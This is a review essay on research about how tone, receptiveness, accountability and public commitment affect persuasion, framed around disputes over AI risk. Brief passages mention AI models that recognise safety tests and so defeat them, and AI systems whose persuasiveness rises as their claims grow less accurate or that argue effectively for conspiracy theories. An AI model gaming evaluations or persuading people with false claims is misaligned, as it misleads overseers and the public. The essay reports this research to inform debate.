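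31 × 0.13 ≈ 4

The actual loss was just under 3 points, and the later experiments showed a similar gap. Hostility may therefore have had other effects that offset part of the loss. Schmid and Werner suggest that readers may find an angry speaker more authentic, pay more attention, or take the anger as a sign of how outrageous the opponent's position is, but they didn't test these explanations. The calculation also assumes that competence ratings influence attitudes, but people may also rate an advocate as more competent because the advocate has already convinced them.

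Alternatively, readers may not have needed to trust the advocate much, because they could follow some of the reasoning themselves. Hostility might reduce persuasion more when people can't check the argument, but none of these experiments compared the two cases.

They also did not test the effects of repeated exposure. Participants read one exchange between strangers and answered questions about it immediately. A colleague who decides from an insult that a researcher is incompetent may stop reading that researcher's work, even if the insult did not make the argument less persuasive. Martel and colleagues asked whether people would reply to a correction, but they asked only once, and only about corrections without insults.

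Schmid and Werner found no sign in their two largest experiments that hostility had less effect on people who care about an issue or enjoy thinking hard, though the overall effect was so small that differences between readers would have been hard to detect. Some established theories of persuasion predict such a difference because they hold that these people, who presumably include experts, judge the arguments and ignore superficial features such as tone.

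### Attacks on a researcher's motives

Gierth and Bromme studied attacks on researchers that contained no insults. They ran two experiments, the first with 144 participants, mostly German students. People read Facebook posts announcing scientific findings on homeopathy, modified food, crime by refugees and childhood vaccination. A comment below each post dismissed the study. Some comments blamed the researchers' incompetence and others their motives, for instance by saying many of them got grants from the pharmaceutical industry. Others said the methods were unsuitable, or that the subject was too complex for such a simple claim.

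Comments about motives lowered the researchers' perceived integrity the most but did not affect their perceived expertise. The type of comment did not affect whether people agreed with the finding, which depended far more on their existing attitudes. Every post in the first experiment had a critical comment under it, so the experiment could show which attacks do more damage, but not whether an attack is worse than no attack.

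Attacks on motives can probably change beliefs. Gierth and Bromme describe a 2018 study by Barnes and colleagues, in which people read a scientific claim along with a criticism of the scientist behind it. They agreed less with the claim when told that the scientist had a conflict of interest or had committed misconduct, and their agreement fell about as much as it did when they were told that the study lacked a control group. Saying that the scientist was badly educated or had a reputation for sloppy work made no difference.

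This result is unfortunate for anyone trying to win over onlookers, because a one-sentence accusation of bias can do as much harm to a scientific claim as finding a real flaw in the study. Readers aren't necessarily wrong to react to a conflict of interest, but they reacted about as strongly to past misconduct that had nothing to do with the claim.

Critics can also lose influence when they have a conflict of interest or lack relevant expertise. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, a 2025 experiment, participants read about a scientist's claim and a critic who disagreed with it. They trusted the scientist slightly more when the critic had a conflict of interest (*d* = 0.15), and more still when the critic's expertise was in an unrelated field (*d* = 0.39). Only readers with greater scientific literacy responded to these details. If that pattern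 extends to specialists, they may pay more attention than the public to who funds whom, which matters in a field where many people on one side work for AI companies.

These experiments presented the conflict of interest as information or in a stranger's comment. An accusation by a rival may work differently, because readers can suspect the rival's motives too. The experiments also measured the effect on the person under suspicion but not on the accuser. Making an accusation may well hurt the accuser, since Dutch pupils in an earlier experiment considered attacks on motives unreasonable in a scientific discussion.

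### Hostile comments by third parties

Even if the researcher and the colleague are both polite, their supporters may be rude. *The “Nasty Effect”* describes an experiment on hostile comments below a blog post about nanotechnology, an emerging technology whose risks most readers knew little about. Uncivil comments polarised readers' views of the risk according to how religious they were and how far they already supported the technology. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest in subject to AI risk. Its result also shows that averages can be misleading, because readers' views can move apart while the average stays the same.

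In their study of the vocabulary program, Tkotz and colleagues similarly predicted that aggressive wording would make readers' opinions more extreme and more confident, but it did neither. Differences between the two studies could explain this. Few people have strong feelings about vocabulary software, and the prospective teachers read about rude experts, not rude members of the public. Hostility by third parties may therefore divide readers mainly when they already have an identity or loyalty tied to the issue, as many people now do with AI.

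### The people doing the arguing

In the experiments on hostile wording, the experimenters wrote the insults and kept the arguments the same. Outside an experiment, someone angry enough to insult another person may also argue less well. Schmid and Werner raise this possibility, though they cite research in which hostile participants in discussions were no less likely than neutral ones to support their position with evidence. Anger may still affect what the writer believes, as it did in Lerner and Keltner's experiments on how people judge risks. The experiments on hostile wording could not test whether writing an insult makes the writer more attached to a position, because none of them asked participants to write anything hostile.

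Even less is known about how hostility affects the person under attack. The participants were nearly all lay people, and most were onlookers. Only 129 of Schmid and Werner's 3,226 participants reported having a doctorate, and nothing suggests that they had worked on vaccines or food safety. Schmid and Werner say that they studied the effect on an audience, not on the person being rebutted, and they note that guides to persuading a science denier face to face advise against hostility.

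So these results give the researcher some reassurance about readers who follow the dispute, but almost none about the colleague, who, unlike those readers, has a position to defend.

Hostility can also drive people out of a debate. Schmid and Werner cite a study of scientists who spoke publicly during the COVID-19 pandemic, in which those who had received more personal attacks reported that this had affected their readiness to speak up. In Schmid and Werner's own experiments, false claims did the most damage when nobody answered them. An insult could therefore distort onlookers' beliefs far more by silencing a well-informed critic than through its tone, and the critic's own beliefs may not change at all.

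## Whether respectful and receptive wording persuades

Receptive wording goes beyond avoiding insults by showing interest in what the other person thinks. Guides to disagreement often recommend it as a way to change minds. In experiments, receptive speakers make a better impression and people are more willing to talk to them, but there is little evidence that they change more beliefs than speakers who give the same arguments plainly.

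### Scoring receptiveness from text

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) studied how people use language to show that they are willing to engage thoughtfully with opposing views, and built a program that scores text for this quality. A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, describes an improved version. For the training data, 2,860 people wrote replies to someone who disagreed with them about policing or about how universities handle sexual assault accusations. Another 5,454 people, who disagreed with the writers, rated how receptive the replies were. The program then estimated how strongly each kind of phrase predicted a high or low rating.

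| Kind of phrase | Examples | Approximate weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I agree", "you are right" | +0.26 |
| Acknowledgement | "I understand", "I see your point" | +0.26 |
| Subjectivity | "I think", "in my opinion" | +0.05 |
| Hedges | "sometimes", "maybe" | +0.04 |
| Positive emotion | "great", "not bad" | +0.03 |
| Reasoning | "because", "therefore" | 0.00 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible", "not good" | −0.01 |
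| Disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.02 |
| Limiters | "just", "only", "simply" | −0.05 |
| Negation | "did not", "never" | −0.07 |

Saying "I agree" once raises the receptiveness score more than using five hedges does. Words like "because" barely change the score, so writers can give their reasons without seeming closed-minded.

People agree only modestly about what sounds receptive. When the program compared two replies rated by the same person, it picked the one that person found more receptive 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Other human raters did no better than the program. A reply that one colleague finds open-minded may therefore seem patronising to another.

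Suppose the researcher writes, "Your safety plan won't work, because the model will simply recognise the test." A receptive version might read, "I agree that we should test models before release, and I understand why your plan depends on it. I think the model will recognise the test, though, and then the plan will fail." This version makes the same objection but adds agreement and acknowledgement, and removes a negation and the word "simply".

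The researcher could also write that the model "may" recognise the test. That would raise the score slightly but weaken the claim. If the researcher is 95% sure, it would mislead the colleague about how sure they are.

Hedging may matter least of the four parts of Minson's (2026) H.E.A.R. advice: hedge your claims, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other perspective and reframe to the positive. In an exploratory analysis in the follow-up study, hedges and phrases like "I think" together accounted for about 4% of the improvement in how readers judged receptive writers, compared with about 27% for agreement and about 13% for acknowledgement.

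People don't necessarily know how to sound receptive. According to Minson's slides at Harvard Kennedy School, those who are simply told to do so become polite and formal instead of engaging with the other view. For example, "With the greatest respect, I must disagree" is very polite but doesn't show that the speaker has understood the other person's view.

### Better impressions, similar opinions

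Yeomans and colleagues first looked for benefits of receptive wording in existing conversations. Senior government managers discussed contentious policies with someone who disagreed, and rated more receptive partners as better teammates and advisers. Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptively received fewer personal attacks from editors they disagreed with. These are correlations, and receptive people may differ from others in ways unrelated to their wording.

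The researchers then taught some writers a "receptiveness recipe". Readers considered these writers more desirable future collaborators and rated their messages as more persuasive. Medical Xpress (2023) reported that the training made people more persuasive, but these ratings don't measure whether readers changed their beliefs. In 2018 the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared such ratings with the messages' actual effects and found that the ratings poorly predicted which of two messages would persuade more.

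The same problem affects an experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Empathizing With the Opposition May Make You More Politically Persuasive*. The experimenters led some writers to see empathy as useful. These writers looked for common ground and used phrases such as "I understand that", and readers from the opposing party found them more likable and persuasive. Independent coders judged their positions to be just as strong as other writers' positions, which at least suggests that sounding receptive doesn't require weakening one's position.

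The follow-up study also had 729 American writers answer a political opponent, about half of them after learning the recipe. Then 2,328 people from the opponent's side read and answered the messages. Readers rated the trained writers about half a point higher on a five-point scale covering trustworthiness, reasonableness, likability and willingness to interact again. Readers also sent the trained writers more receptive replies (*d* = 0.31), although they knew nothing about the training. Their view of the writer's political side improved too, but by less than a tenth of a point.

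Receptiveness therefore does not seem to lead the other person to dominate the conversation. In an earlier part of the study, 119 pairs of government managers discussed topics such as the death penalty over five rounds of messages. The partner who started out less receptive usually became more so, while the more receptive partner stayed about the same. The managers were experienced professionals who disagreed directly, so they resemble the researcher and the colleague more than most participants in research on tone do. But they weren't arguing about their own specialities, and the analysis covered their language and their opinions of each other, not whether they changed their minds about the death penalty.

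*Social perspective-taking as a catalyst to building common ground between opposing parties*, an experiment by Hwangpo, Gehlbach and colleagues that did measure opinions, again found a gap between liking and persuasion. It analysed responses from 558 American adults. Participants said whether they supported a national requirement for schools to teach climate change, read a post by an invented teacher who argued for the opposite position, and then gave their opinion again.

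One group read a post with only the counter-argument. In a second group's version, the teacher first set out arguments that the reader probably found convincing and called them valid. In a third group's version, the teacher expressed appreciation for the reader's good intentions, such as wanting the best for children. The table gives effects compared with the counter-argument alone.

| Outcome (*d*) | Acknowledging the reader's arguments | Acknowledging the reader's intentions |
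|---|---|---|
| The teacher took the reader's perspective | 1.12 | 0.45 |
| The teacher is similar to the reader | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| The teacher and the information were fair | 1.37 | 0.56 |
| Expected relationship with the teacher | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Opinion moved towards the teacher's side | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Acknowledging arguments improved the relationship about twice as much as acknowledging intentions did. The researchers had tentatively expected the reverse. The news site Silicon Canals points out that some of the effect on fairness came from the study's design, because a post that includes the reader's arguments really is more balanced.

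Neither effect on opinion was statistically significant. Across all three groups, opinions moved an average of 0.80 points towards the teacher's side on a ten-point scale. The supplement, *Social Perspective-Taking as a Catalyst*, reports that acknowledging arguments added an estimated 0.23 points (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.58), so the experiment couldn't rule out a useful benefit. It also lacked a comparison group that read nothing, so some of the 0.80 points may reflect people answering the same question slightly differently the second time.

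Acknowledging the reader's arguments may also have made readers more open to the teacher while reminding them of good reasons to keep their original view. The researcher has the same problem when giving a good summary of the colleague's case before criticising it. There was no sign in the experiment that acknowledging arguments made readers harder to persuade overall, and a colleague who already knows the arguments does not need to be reminded of them.

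### Listening without judging

A speaker can show more openness in a conversation than in a single message, by asking questions and listening to the answers. Kalla and Broockman (2019) tested this through door-to-door canvassing in the United States, in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*. In their first experiment, canvassers reached 2,374 voters to talk about unauthorised immigrants.

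In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and did not express disapproval of the answer. They told a story about an immigrant they knew, or about themselves if they were immigrants, and asked about a time when someone had shown the voter compassion. They also corrected misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies. The short version left out the exchange of stories but kept the arguments. A third group of voters had a brief conversation about something else.

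The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the effect lasted at least four months. The conversation with arguments alone had an effect of 0.02, which could have been chance, and was significantly less effective than the full conversation. The full conversation's effect is small, but the average includes people who opened the door and then declined to talk. Among those who began the conversation, Kalla and Broockman estimate an effect of 0.12. The average share of welcoming policies that voters strongly supported rose from 29% to 33%.

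Campaigners often cite this research as evidence for listening, but the full conversation was longer than the short one, averaging eleven minutes instead of five, and included stories, which give people new information as well as making them feel respected. In a second experiment, on attitudes to transgender people, showing a video of someone else's story had the same effect, 0.08, whether or not canvassers also exchanged personal stories. Kalla and Broockman (2023) later tried to separate the effects of these components in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*. Their evidence favoured "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experiences of someone in the group concerned.

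In 2025 Santoro, Broockman, Kalla and Porat tested the effect of listening separately, in *Listen for a change?* Experienced canvassers talked to people over video about unauthorised immigrants. The experimenters varied whether the canvassers listened attentively and without judgement, and whether they told a persuasive story. The story changed attitudes, and the change lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but didn't make the story more persuasive.

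This is strong evidence against the idea that people must feel heard before an argument can persuade them. The researcher still has a good reason to listen. The canvassers' prepared story suited most listeners, but a researcher who doesn't know why the colleague's estimate is 5% may spend an hour refuting reasons the colleague never held.

### Replies that changed someone's view

On ChangeMyView, a forum on Reddit, people post an opinion with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. They award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their view, even partly. In *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues compared replies that earned a delta with similar but unsuccessful replies to the same post.

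Successful replies tended to be longer and calmer, with more links to outside sources. They also used different words from the original post, which suggests that they brought in new points. Some back-and-forth was associated with success, but very long exchanges usually failed. Throughline Group's *How To Change Someone's Mind* (2016), a summary for people who speak to the media, also links success to phrases such as "for example" and to hedging, which surprised its author.

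*An inclusive real world investigation of persuasion in language and verbal behavior*, a later study of the same forum, considered many features of language together. Longer, more analytical and harder-to-read messages were more likely to change someone's view. The link with reading difficulty presumably arises because complicated arguments often need complicated sentences, not because difficulty itself persuades people.

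Forum users report when they change their own minds, which makes the data more relevant than ratings of likability. But these users volunteer to have their views challenged, and the forum's rules ban rude or hostile comments, so the data are weak evidence about the effect of insults. It is also unclear whether the hedges themselves persuaded people. They may have made writers seem open-minded, or careful writers may have hedged more and also argued better.

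### Separating facts from manner with AI

People find it hard to change their manner without changing their arguments. Researchers can instruct conversational AI systems to vary the two separately in conversations with thousands of people, and have used these systems to test which matters more.

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it and explain why they believed it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then answered each person's evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

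The model was well informed, patient and polite, so this experiment couldn't show which of these qualities changed people's minds. Follow-up studies in 2025 varied them.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues had 955 people discuss a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with an AI system. They varied whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, and whether the system used a human-like conversational tone. The conversations reduced belief in every condition, and the effect did not differ significantly between conditions.

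In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand told an AI model to persuade people without using factual evidence, and the conversations lost most of their persuasive effect. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, AI systems were also much less persuasive when they couldn't use facts.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports by far the largest test of persuasion strategies, with almost 77,000 people in the UK, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Telling a model to focus on facts and information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Telling it to use deep canvassing, the kind of non-judgmental conversation that Kalla and Broockman studied, made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did. Models generally persuaded more when they made more factual claims.

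The deep canvassing result suggests that a researcher with only a few minutes of the colleague's attention should spend most of them on the evidence. It doesn't show that people dislike empathy, because a model that uses its turns to ask about someone's experiences has fewer left for information, and people may value sympathetic questions less from software than from a person on the doorstep.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025) more directly compared conversations in which an AI argued its case with ones in which it conducted a motivational interview, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change. Both methods changed opinions on immigration and education, and the differences between them were generally not significant within groups of people with similar starting views. The study had a little over 300 people per method on each issue, so it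 could easily have missed a small advantage for either.

Motivational interviewing may still help when people have reasons to change but haven't acted on them. In a 2025 trial, *Informational briefing followed by LLM-guided motivational interview increases MMR vaccination intent*, parents hesitant about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine became more willing to vaccinate their children. But they had read a factual briefing first, so the trial can't show how much the interview added.

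Factual claims in these experiments could persuade people even when the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. In a 2026 study, Costello and colleagues instructed an AI system to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief in them about as effectively as it lowered belief when arguing against them. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting them.

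Hearing a second speaker argue the other side may give people some protection against a misleading argument. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 with help from AI. When a single AI adviser argued against a correct answer, people abandoned that answer about half the time. When two AI systems argued opposite sides, overall accuracy rose from 63% to 70%. The experiment did not vary how politely the AI systems argued.

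Two differences limit what these results imply for AI risk. First, people who believe a conspiracy theory often haven't heard the evidence against it, and much of that evidence is easy to check. Experts have usually heard the arguments about AI risk, and those arguments are usually harder to check. Second, the AI systems were never insulting, so although a plain tone worked as well as a conversational one, the results don't show whether a contemptuous tone would.

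### What a longer conversation is worth

The clearest advantage of receptiveness is that people want to keep talking. *Beyond persuasion* (Minson, Hagmann and Luo, 2023) reports five experiments on disagreements about COVID-19 vaccines. Some supporters of vaccination learned to write receptively, and others were told to be as persuasive as possible. The two groups were about equally persuasive, but vaccine-hesitant people found the receptive writers more reasonable and trustworthy, and were more interested in their views on other subjects. In another experiment, people became 50% more willing to discuss vaccines after learning about receptiveness and hearing that the other person had learned about it too.

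A respectful tone increased people's reported openness to alternative views in *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* (2025), in which 3,231 participants in the UK and the US received an AI-written challenge to their opinion on the issue they cared about most. Using evidence instead of emotion also increased reported openness, but signalling a willingness to compromise made no significant difference.

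People who feel open to other views may still not adopt them. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023) paired Americans who disagreed about gun control. In some pairs, an AI assistant suggested more understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages. The suggestions improved the tone and quality of the conversations but did not change opinions on gun policy.

A researcher might do better to call a colleague than to perfect the wording of an email. In the experiments in *Spoken disagreement is more constructive than written disagreement* (2026), people who talked understood each other better and had less conflict than people who wrote.

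In an interview with Civic Science Fellows, Minson is cautious about whether goodwill leads to persuasion. She says that wanting to talk to someone again makes a good later conversation more likely "and perhaps, persuasion in the future." That is plausible for AI risk, where a colleague may need several conversations to explain the basis for their estimate and consider an unfamiliar argument. But these experiments mostly ended after one conversation, and forecasters who argued respectfully about AI risk for weeks still disagreed at the end. Nobody has yet randomly assigned experts to receptive or blunt critics and followed them long enough to see whose estimates change.

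## How an audience changes a disagreement

When the researcher and the colleague argue on a conference panel or in a public thread, other people are listening too. Some haven't made up their minds, and others already agree with the researcher. The colleague and these two groups want different things from the exchange, so a remark can succeed with one and fail with another.

Suppose a researcher's colleague tells a conference that a safety plan has passed every test, and the researcher answers, "It passed because you chose the tests." The researcher's supporters laugh and quote the line online. Undecided listeners learn that a plan can look safe if its designers pick easy tests. But the colleague hears an accusation of cheating, made in front of people who may review the colleague's next grant application, and will probably spend the rest of the session defending the tests. If the researcher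 had asked about the tests over lunch, the colleague might have admitted that two of them were easy, but nobody else would have heard it.

### Having to justify an opinion

Psychologists use the word *accountability* for the expectation of having to justify one's views to somebody. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on how this expectation affects judgement and concluded that it makes people more self-critical only under fairly special conditions. People must learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves, and they must not know what the listener thinks. It also helps if the listener is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants an accurate answer, and cares more about how people reason than about what they conclude.

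In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested the first two conditions on 325 people at the University of California. Participants gave their opinions on affirmative action, tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some believed their answers were confidential. Others expected to explain their opinions on tape to a liberal participant, a conservative participant, or one whose politics they didn't know. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half did so afterwards, when those who expected a conversation had already committed themselves to opinions their partner would see.

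Coders then scored the complexity of the written thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that killing is wrong would score 1. Adding a worry about leaving terrible crimes unpunished would raise the score to about 3. Opinions were also on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers were more liberal.

| Expected listener | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinion first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinion first |
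|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People thought in the most complex way when they had not yet committed to a position and couldn't guess what their listener wanted to hear. Those who had already given an opinion and expected to defend it thought more simply, and mostly looked for reasons they were right. Giving an opinion confidentially did not have this effect.

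Participants who knew their listener's politics shifted their own views towards the listener's, but only if they had written down their thoughts first. Tetlock and colleagues had expected this shift to be almost automatic. The results suggest instead that participants tried to see the issues as their listener would, and partly persuaded themselves in the process.

A shift towards an audience's view may not last. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock described "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience and return to their old position once it has gone. If a colleague's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 5% to 15% during a meeting full of worried safety researchers, asking again in private a month later would help show whether the change has lasted.

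The experiment measured how people thought but didn't measure whether they were right, and somebody can weigh both sides carefully and still be wrong. Even the highest-scoring group averaged only about 2 out of 7.

Researchers disagree about how often accountability helps. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* reviewed 266 experiments and found many desirable effects on people's decisions and behaviour, but Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Both could be right if experimenters prefer to study the more promising forms. The newer *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that accountability did not significantly improve people's moral judgements, whether they had to answer for their reasoning or for the result.

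The distinction between judging people on their reasoning and judging them on their results matters for AI risk. Tetlock and Mellers discuss it for intelligence analysts in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*. Analysts judged only on results may be blamed for events nobody could have foreseen, and may respond by defending a bad forecast as basically right but early. If they are judged only on their reasoning, they may learn to look rigorous without understanding the world any better. Forecasters of AI progress can be judged on both, but people who estimate the risk of extinction can be judged only on their reasoning.

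Most established experts on AI risk have already published their views and know what their critics think, which makes self-criticism harder. It is easier on a new question, such as how to interpret an odd result from a model released last week. A researcher and a colleague could each write down their reasoning before learning the other's opinion, then explain it to a well-informed third person whose view neither of them knows.

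Experts who often argue in public may become less willing to change their minds. Christensen and Moynihan found that having to justify their answers made politicians more biased and the public less so. They considered whether people with rigid views go into politics or the job teaches politicians to hold to their positions. Their results suggest that the job is responsible. If the first explanation were true, members of the public who care a lot about politics should resemble politicians, but having to justify their answers reduced their bias the most. Scientists who regularly defend the same position on AI on panels may be learning to do the same as politicians.

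### Public commitment

In 1955 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard studied how people stick to an answer once they have given it. Students judged which of several lines matched another in length, and heard other people agree on a wrong answer. Some students first wrote their own answer on a sheet they would sign and hand in. Others wrote it on a sheet they would throw away, or on a child's writing pad that they wiped clean after each answer. Another group wrote nothing.

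The students who wrote their answers on paper went along with the group much less often than those who wrote nothing. Even writing on the pad reduced conformity somewhat. Signing the sheet made little difference, so people may feel bound by an answer that nobody else will see.

Commitment protected people from error in this experiment because the group was wrong, but it would have been harmful if the group had been right. A sceptic about AI risk who publishes an estimate of 1% will find it easier to resist both a fashionable panic and a good argument.

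People can be more reluctant to abandon a position they have committed to when they feel insecure. Tetlock and colleagues describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw in which people decided how much more to invest in a failing policy. They invested most when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. An established professor may therefore find it easier to retract a forecast than a junior employee whose reputation rests on it. This fits the evidence that senior geologists were among the first to accept that continents move.

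Supporters can also make it hard to back down. Negotiators who expect to justify a deal to the people they represent have more trouble reaching a compromise, probably because they want to look strong. The researcher and the colleague may each face the same pressure in a public argument, even if neither chose to represent anyone.

*Integrity and accountability are core parts of rationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues from personal experience that people who face punishment for departing from principles they once stated will keep those principles for too long. The post recommends answering to a small group of trusted people who look closely at one's conduct, instead of to "the public", which is bound to misunderstand some of it. But a group that is too small or too like-minded will miss mistakes. One reader added that abandoning a principle is fine if the person says so openly.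 Experts could make this easier by publishing, along with an estimate, the evidence that would change it, so that changing their minds would be consistent with what they had said.

### What it costs to admit a mistake

Scientists seem to overestimate how much admitting an error would hurt them. In 2015 Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg gave 281 published scientists scenarios in which another team had failed to reproduce a researcher's finding. The scientists expected a failed replication to harm a researcher's reputation more than it actually did among peers. The scientists also thought better of a researcher who admitted being wrong than of one who didn't.

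In 2016, Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek found that people judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to failed replications than by whether their original results were true. Their surveys covered 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers.

The public also seems to forgive scientists who correct themselves. In two studies by Marlene Altenmüller and colleagues, 702 people in total read about researchers who either did or did not criticise their own earlier work and support reforms. Readers found the self-critical researchers more trustworthy and their work more credible. In 2024 Jonah Koetke and colleagues reported five studies, with 2,034 participants, on intellectual humility, or willingness to recognise that one might be wrong. Describing a scientist as intellectually humble raised people's trust in the scientist and their belief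 in the scientist's research. The effect on belief is unusual, since most studies of manner find an effect mainly on trust. But admitting that one might be wrong is easier than admitting a particular error, and these readers had no stake in the research.

In all these studies people judged imaginary scientists or brief descriptions, but records of retracted papers show what happens to real scientists. In 2013 Susan Feng Lu and colleagues compared the earlier work of scientists who had retracted a paper with closely matched papers by others. Citations to the earlier work fell by an average of 6.9% a year after a retraction, but not when the scientists had reported the error themselves. This doesn't prove that reporting an error protects a reputation, because scientists who report their own errors have usually made honest ones, while many of the other retractions involve fraud.

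Changing one's mind about AI risk can mean leaving a side in the debate, unlike retracting a paper. A safety researcher who decides that the danger is small may impress neutral scientists but lose friends, funders and invitations. None of these studies measured those losses.

In Hornsey's experiments, reported in *Keeping it in-house*, people thought it less appropriate for members to criticise their group to outsiders than to do so within the group. An AI safety researcher who tells a sceptical journalist that a famous argument for catastrophe is weak might therefore be resented more than one who says so at a safety workshop. If this deters researchers from speaking publicly, the journalist's readers, who would benefit most from hearing the criticism, may never learn that safety researchers disagree among themselves.

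### Whether to answer at all

Scientists sometimes refuse to debate people who spread false claims, for fear of giving them publicity or strengthening their supporters' beliefs. In 2019 the psychologists Philipp Schmid and Cornelia Betsch tested what happens to an audience when nobody answers. They ran six experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States, five about vaccination and one about climate change. Participants heard or read an interview with a science denier, Schmid and Betsch's term for someone who rejects well-established findings. In some versions, an advocate for science replied.

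The advocate replied by giving the facts, such as a vaccine's safety record, by exposing a misleading technique, or by doing both. For example, if the denier demanded a vaccine that was 100% safe, the advocate pointed out that no medical product can meet that standard, not even aspirin. Schmid and Betsch measured people's attitudes to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to get vaccinated or act, before and after. The table gives their pooled effect sizes, in a version of *d* with a small correction.

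| Comparison | Attitude | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| After the discussion instead of before it | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Some reply instead of none | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Giving the facts instead of not giving them | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Exposing the technique instead of not exposing it | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Both kinds of reply instead of one | +0.14 | +0.09 |

The denier did the most damage when nobody answered. Either kind of reply helped, and the small extra benefit of using both could have been due to chance. Replies did not backfire, even among American conservatives or people who already doubted vaccines. The denier swayed these groups more easily, and a reply seemed to help them most, though Schmid and Betsch treat that last result as only suggestive.

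A reply usually reduced the damage, but in five of the six experiments the discussion still tended to leave the audience less favourable to the scientific position. Schmid and Betsch therefore make an exception to their advice, saying that a scientist should refuse to take part if refusing would cancel the event. They measured the effects immediately, so the experiments don't show how long the benefit of a reply lasts.

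Neither side in the dispute over AI catastrophe has the kind of evidence that supports vaccination, so neither can fairly treat the other as science deniers. The advice to answer false claims still seems sound for narrower ones that people can check, such as a false statement about what a safety test found. Schmid and Werner found that even a rude answer is better for onlookers than none.

Exposing a technique could affect the opponent quite differently from onlookers. Onlookers may be grateful to learn that "prove that AI will never escape" is an impossible demand, while the person who made it may hear that they are dishonest or can't reason. Schmid and Betsch did not study the effect on the denier, so a researcher who also hopes to persuade the colleague would be safer asking what proof the colleague would accept.

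### Rude allies and rude opponents

Rudeness can affect how onlookers see a whole side, not just the rude person. James Druckman and colleagues (2019) showed this in an experiment with about 4,000 American supporters of the two main parties. Each read a segment in the style of Fox News or MSNBC, in which the host argued about oil pipelines either civilly or with insults. Fox counted as the Republicans' own outlet and MSNBC as the Democrats'. In a pretest, readers found the civil and rude versions about equally effective as arguments.

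The table shows average answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Own side, civil | Own side, rude | Other side, civil | Other side, rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own party on oil | 73 | 68 | 63 | 67 |
| Warmth towards own party | 78 | 75 | 75 | 78 |
| Trust in own party | 62 | 58 | 60 | 64 |
| Warmth towards other party | 23 | 27 | 28 | 23 |

Rude hosts reduced support for their own side, regardless of the reader's party. Republicans who saw a Fox host insult Democrats liked the Republican Party slightly less, liked the Democrats slightly more, and agreed less with their own party about oil. Republicans who saw a rude MSNBC host moved closer to the Republican Party. Readers generally considered their own side's segments more civil than the other side's, but they still reacted to the insults.

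The changes are large compared with how much the hosts persuaded people, though they look small on their own. When the hosts were civil, people's agreement with their own party differed by 10 points depending on which side's host they had read, compared with 1 point when the hosts were rude. The effect of rudeness on opinions was roughly 0.2 standard deviations, somewhat more than Schmid and Werner found for attitudes to vaccines and modified food.

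Party loyalty may explain part of the difference. Readers who see an ally behave badly can distance themselves from their party by disagreeing with it about oil. The vaccine advocate in Schmid and Werner's experiments didn't represent a group that readers belonged to. Druckman and colleagues also chose a subject few people had firm opinions about, so their readers may have been unusually easy to sway.

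People now belong to camps on AI risk too, though these are looser than political parties and nobody has repeated the experiment with them. If the result carries over, a safety advocate who mocks sceptics could put off some people who already worry about AI. The advocate may not notice, because the supporters who reply will mostly be those who enjoyed the mockery. Druckman and colleagues suspect that partisan hosts stay rude for a similar reason, since conflict attracts viewers even if it makes them think less of their own party.

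### What a debate vote can show

In an Oxford-style debate, two teams argue over a motion and the audience votes before and after. The team whose share of the vote rises more wins. In 2016 Justine Zhang and colleagues studied transcripts of such debates and found that, in the discussion between the opening and closing speeches, winning teams spent more time addressing their opponents' points, while losing teams kept promoting their own. Experts might reasonably conclude that onlookers like to see a debater deal with the other side's case, although the teams that did so may also have had better arguments.

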